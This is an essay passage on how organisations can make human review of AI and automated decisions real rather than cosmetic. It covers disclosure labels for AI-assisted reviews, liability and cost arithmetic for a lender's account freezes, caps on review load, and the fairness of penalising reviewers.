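The Linux kernel has separate tags for different kinds of help, so a reader can tell what each person is claiming. "Tested-by" means that a person ran the change successfully in some environment. "Reviewed-by" means that they reviewed the change technically and consider it ready to include, though they don't guarantee that it works.

*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a project that asks reviewers of AI-generated mathematics to state the scope of their work, any conflicts of interest, any substantial help from AI, and their uncertainty. The project also labels each review by how the reviewer produced it. "H" means that a human wrote it and disclosed no substantial AI help, "HA" that a human wrote it with such help, and "AH" that AI led the analysis but a human independently checked and adopted it. An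 AH review can still be real oversight if the human checked the mathematics deeply enough to support the verdict.

Specific statements discourage cosmetic sign-off because they are easier to disprove. Nobody can show that a click on "approved" was false, but if the lender's employee has to state which transaction made the account suspicious, a supervisor can check the file. However, people soon learn to paste the same sentence every time or let a chatbot write it. Ye points out that even a complete trace of how a judgment arose can't show whether the reviewer has taken responsibility for it. Asking the employee to defend a few randomly chosen decisions in conversation would be a better test.

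The form should also let reviewers mark items "not checked". If the employee can properly check only 80 of the 300 freezes, she could record the other 220 honestly, and her managers would see each day how many more reviewer hours they need. But this works only if the lender can't punish her for using the option and must do something other than freeze the 220 accounts.

### Making the organisation prove it and pay for it

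One lawful way to handle the 220 is to admit that software is making those decisions and give customers the legal safeguards. But few customers would ask for a review, and Green points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to. An organisation that openly automates decisions should therefore also have to audit a random sample of the uncontested ones.

An organisation that instead claims that people make the decisions should have to prove it. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest it might have to show several things: minimum time budgeted for review, access to the original evidence, a working way to raise objections, a named person responsible for the whole system, and failure thresholds at which the system must stop. They also want reviewers to have organisational protection, which Day apparently lacked. Companies can fake paperwork, so a regulator would also need results from a test, such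 as one using errors planted for reviewers to catch.

Under data protection law, the lender is still liable for the freezes, no matter who clicks "approve". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that a system that relies on an overloaded reviewer to carry responsibility is "designed for blame rather than for control". It also notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviewed the agent's work.

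Mukherjee and Chang propose strict liability for the enterprise, or no-fault compensation, where human and machine contributions are too mixed to trace. Under strict liability, a victim must show that the system harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. The company would then have much less to gain from a scapegoat, because it would owe the same amount whoever had signed off on the output.

Even this may not pay for a proper review. Suppose that 24 of the 300 freezes are wrong each day, the employee catches three, and each of the remaining 21 costs a customer £200, for a total of £4,200 a day. Three more reviewers at £200 a day each would give the team time to check every freeze. If they then caught 20 of the 24 errors, the harm would fall to £800, so the lender would spend £600 a day to save £3,400.

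That holds only if every customer claims. If 5% do, the lender would be spending £600 to cut its daily bill by £170, from £210 to £40, which isn't worth it. To give the company the right incentive, the law would have to make it find and compensate everyone affected, or a regulator would have to fine it for errors found in an audit. The law should also stop the company from recovering the money from the employee.

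### Limiting what reaches the reviewer

Most of these remedies are meant to make people review better, but *Flow-by-Flow*, by Hiroki Naito, proposes sending them less to review. Naito points out that real review is impossible once the work takes more hours than the reviewers have, as it does with the 300 account freezes.

An organisation can hire more people, but the review load may soon outgrow them. If reviews now fill half the available hours and the load grows by 30% a year, the hours run out in about 2.6 years, because 1.3^2.6 is about 2. Doubling the staff adds only another 2.6 years. A limit on the number of items stops that part of the growth, although people may respond by making each item longer.

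Naito designed the scheme for patent offices, journals and other institutions that anyone can send work to. It has three parts:

- A score estimates the burden of each submission from things that a clerk can count, such as pages, claims and references, without judging the content.
- A cap limits the hours that reviewers spend in each period, and unfinished work waits for the next one.
- Submitters who exceed their allowance, or whose submission scores too high, must pay for each extra one with their own time.

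The score divides each count by the usual figure for the field and multiplies the results. A patent application with twice the usual pages, claims and references would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Counts below the usual figure don't reduce the score, so an applicant can't offset a very long document by citing few sources.

For the third part, Naito imagines applicants waiting for hours at an office that verifies their identity. Submitting 100,000 drafts written by a language model would then require people to sit through 100,000 waits. Naito describes this only to show that such a scheme is possible, and doesn't recommend it because it would be hardest on people who are disabled, poor or far from an office.

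In a simulation, combining a submission limit with the score delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. The inputs were assumptions, and the advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to defeat the score within about six years. The limit looks more dependable than the score. It protects reviewers' time even when the score is wrong, and it never does worse than strengthening supervision alone if it takes no resources away from review.

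A cap leaves the excess work in a queue, and a growing queue can harm people too. An inventor may lose investors while she waits for a patent, and a limit on court cases would deny people a right. But applicants can see a queue and complain about a nine-month wait, while few can tell that a reviewer spent a minute on their file.

A lender has an easier task because its own software proposes the freezes. It could limit the software to 80 proposals a day, with the most serious cases first. Some fraud would get through, and the lender would have to weigh that loss against the cost of another reviewer. It now avoids that choice by having one person approve everything.

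### Does punishing reviewers make things worse?

Penalties for careless signatures seem to invite the blame-shifting they are meant to prevent. If the law fines reviewers who miss errors, an employer can overload them, wait for a mistake and let the regulator punish the most junior person involved. Good reviewers would leave, and those who stayed might reject anything doubtful. An employee who rejected all 300 freezes would catch every wrong one, but would also block the 276 that were right.

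Penalties for missed errors also deter less as AI systems improve. A reviewer who skips a check risks punishment only if that item is wrong. If the share of wrong items falls from 8% to 0.5%, the penalty has to be 16 times as large to deter her as much. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research by Bastani and Cachon, which found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant also rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

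The objection is therefore right about punishing people for errors they failed to catch, but much weaker against punishing them for lying about what they checked. Stephan could not have verified 400 affidavits a day, but he could have refused to swear that he knew the facts. If signers face no consequences for false statements, courts and customers can't rely on the honest ones either.

An investigator can reduce the unfairness by starting with the people who designed the job. The investigator should ask whether anyone could have done the review properly with the time and evidence provided, and whether earlier objections led to changes. If either answer is no, the employer should bear the penalty for the failed review, and the reviewer should at most answer for a false statement that she was free not to make. Day's dispute with Cigna suggests how much that freedom matters. A reviewer who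 faces dismissal for taking six minutes needs protection from punishment if she refuses to sign. Otherwise, only people who can afford to lose their jobs will refuse.
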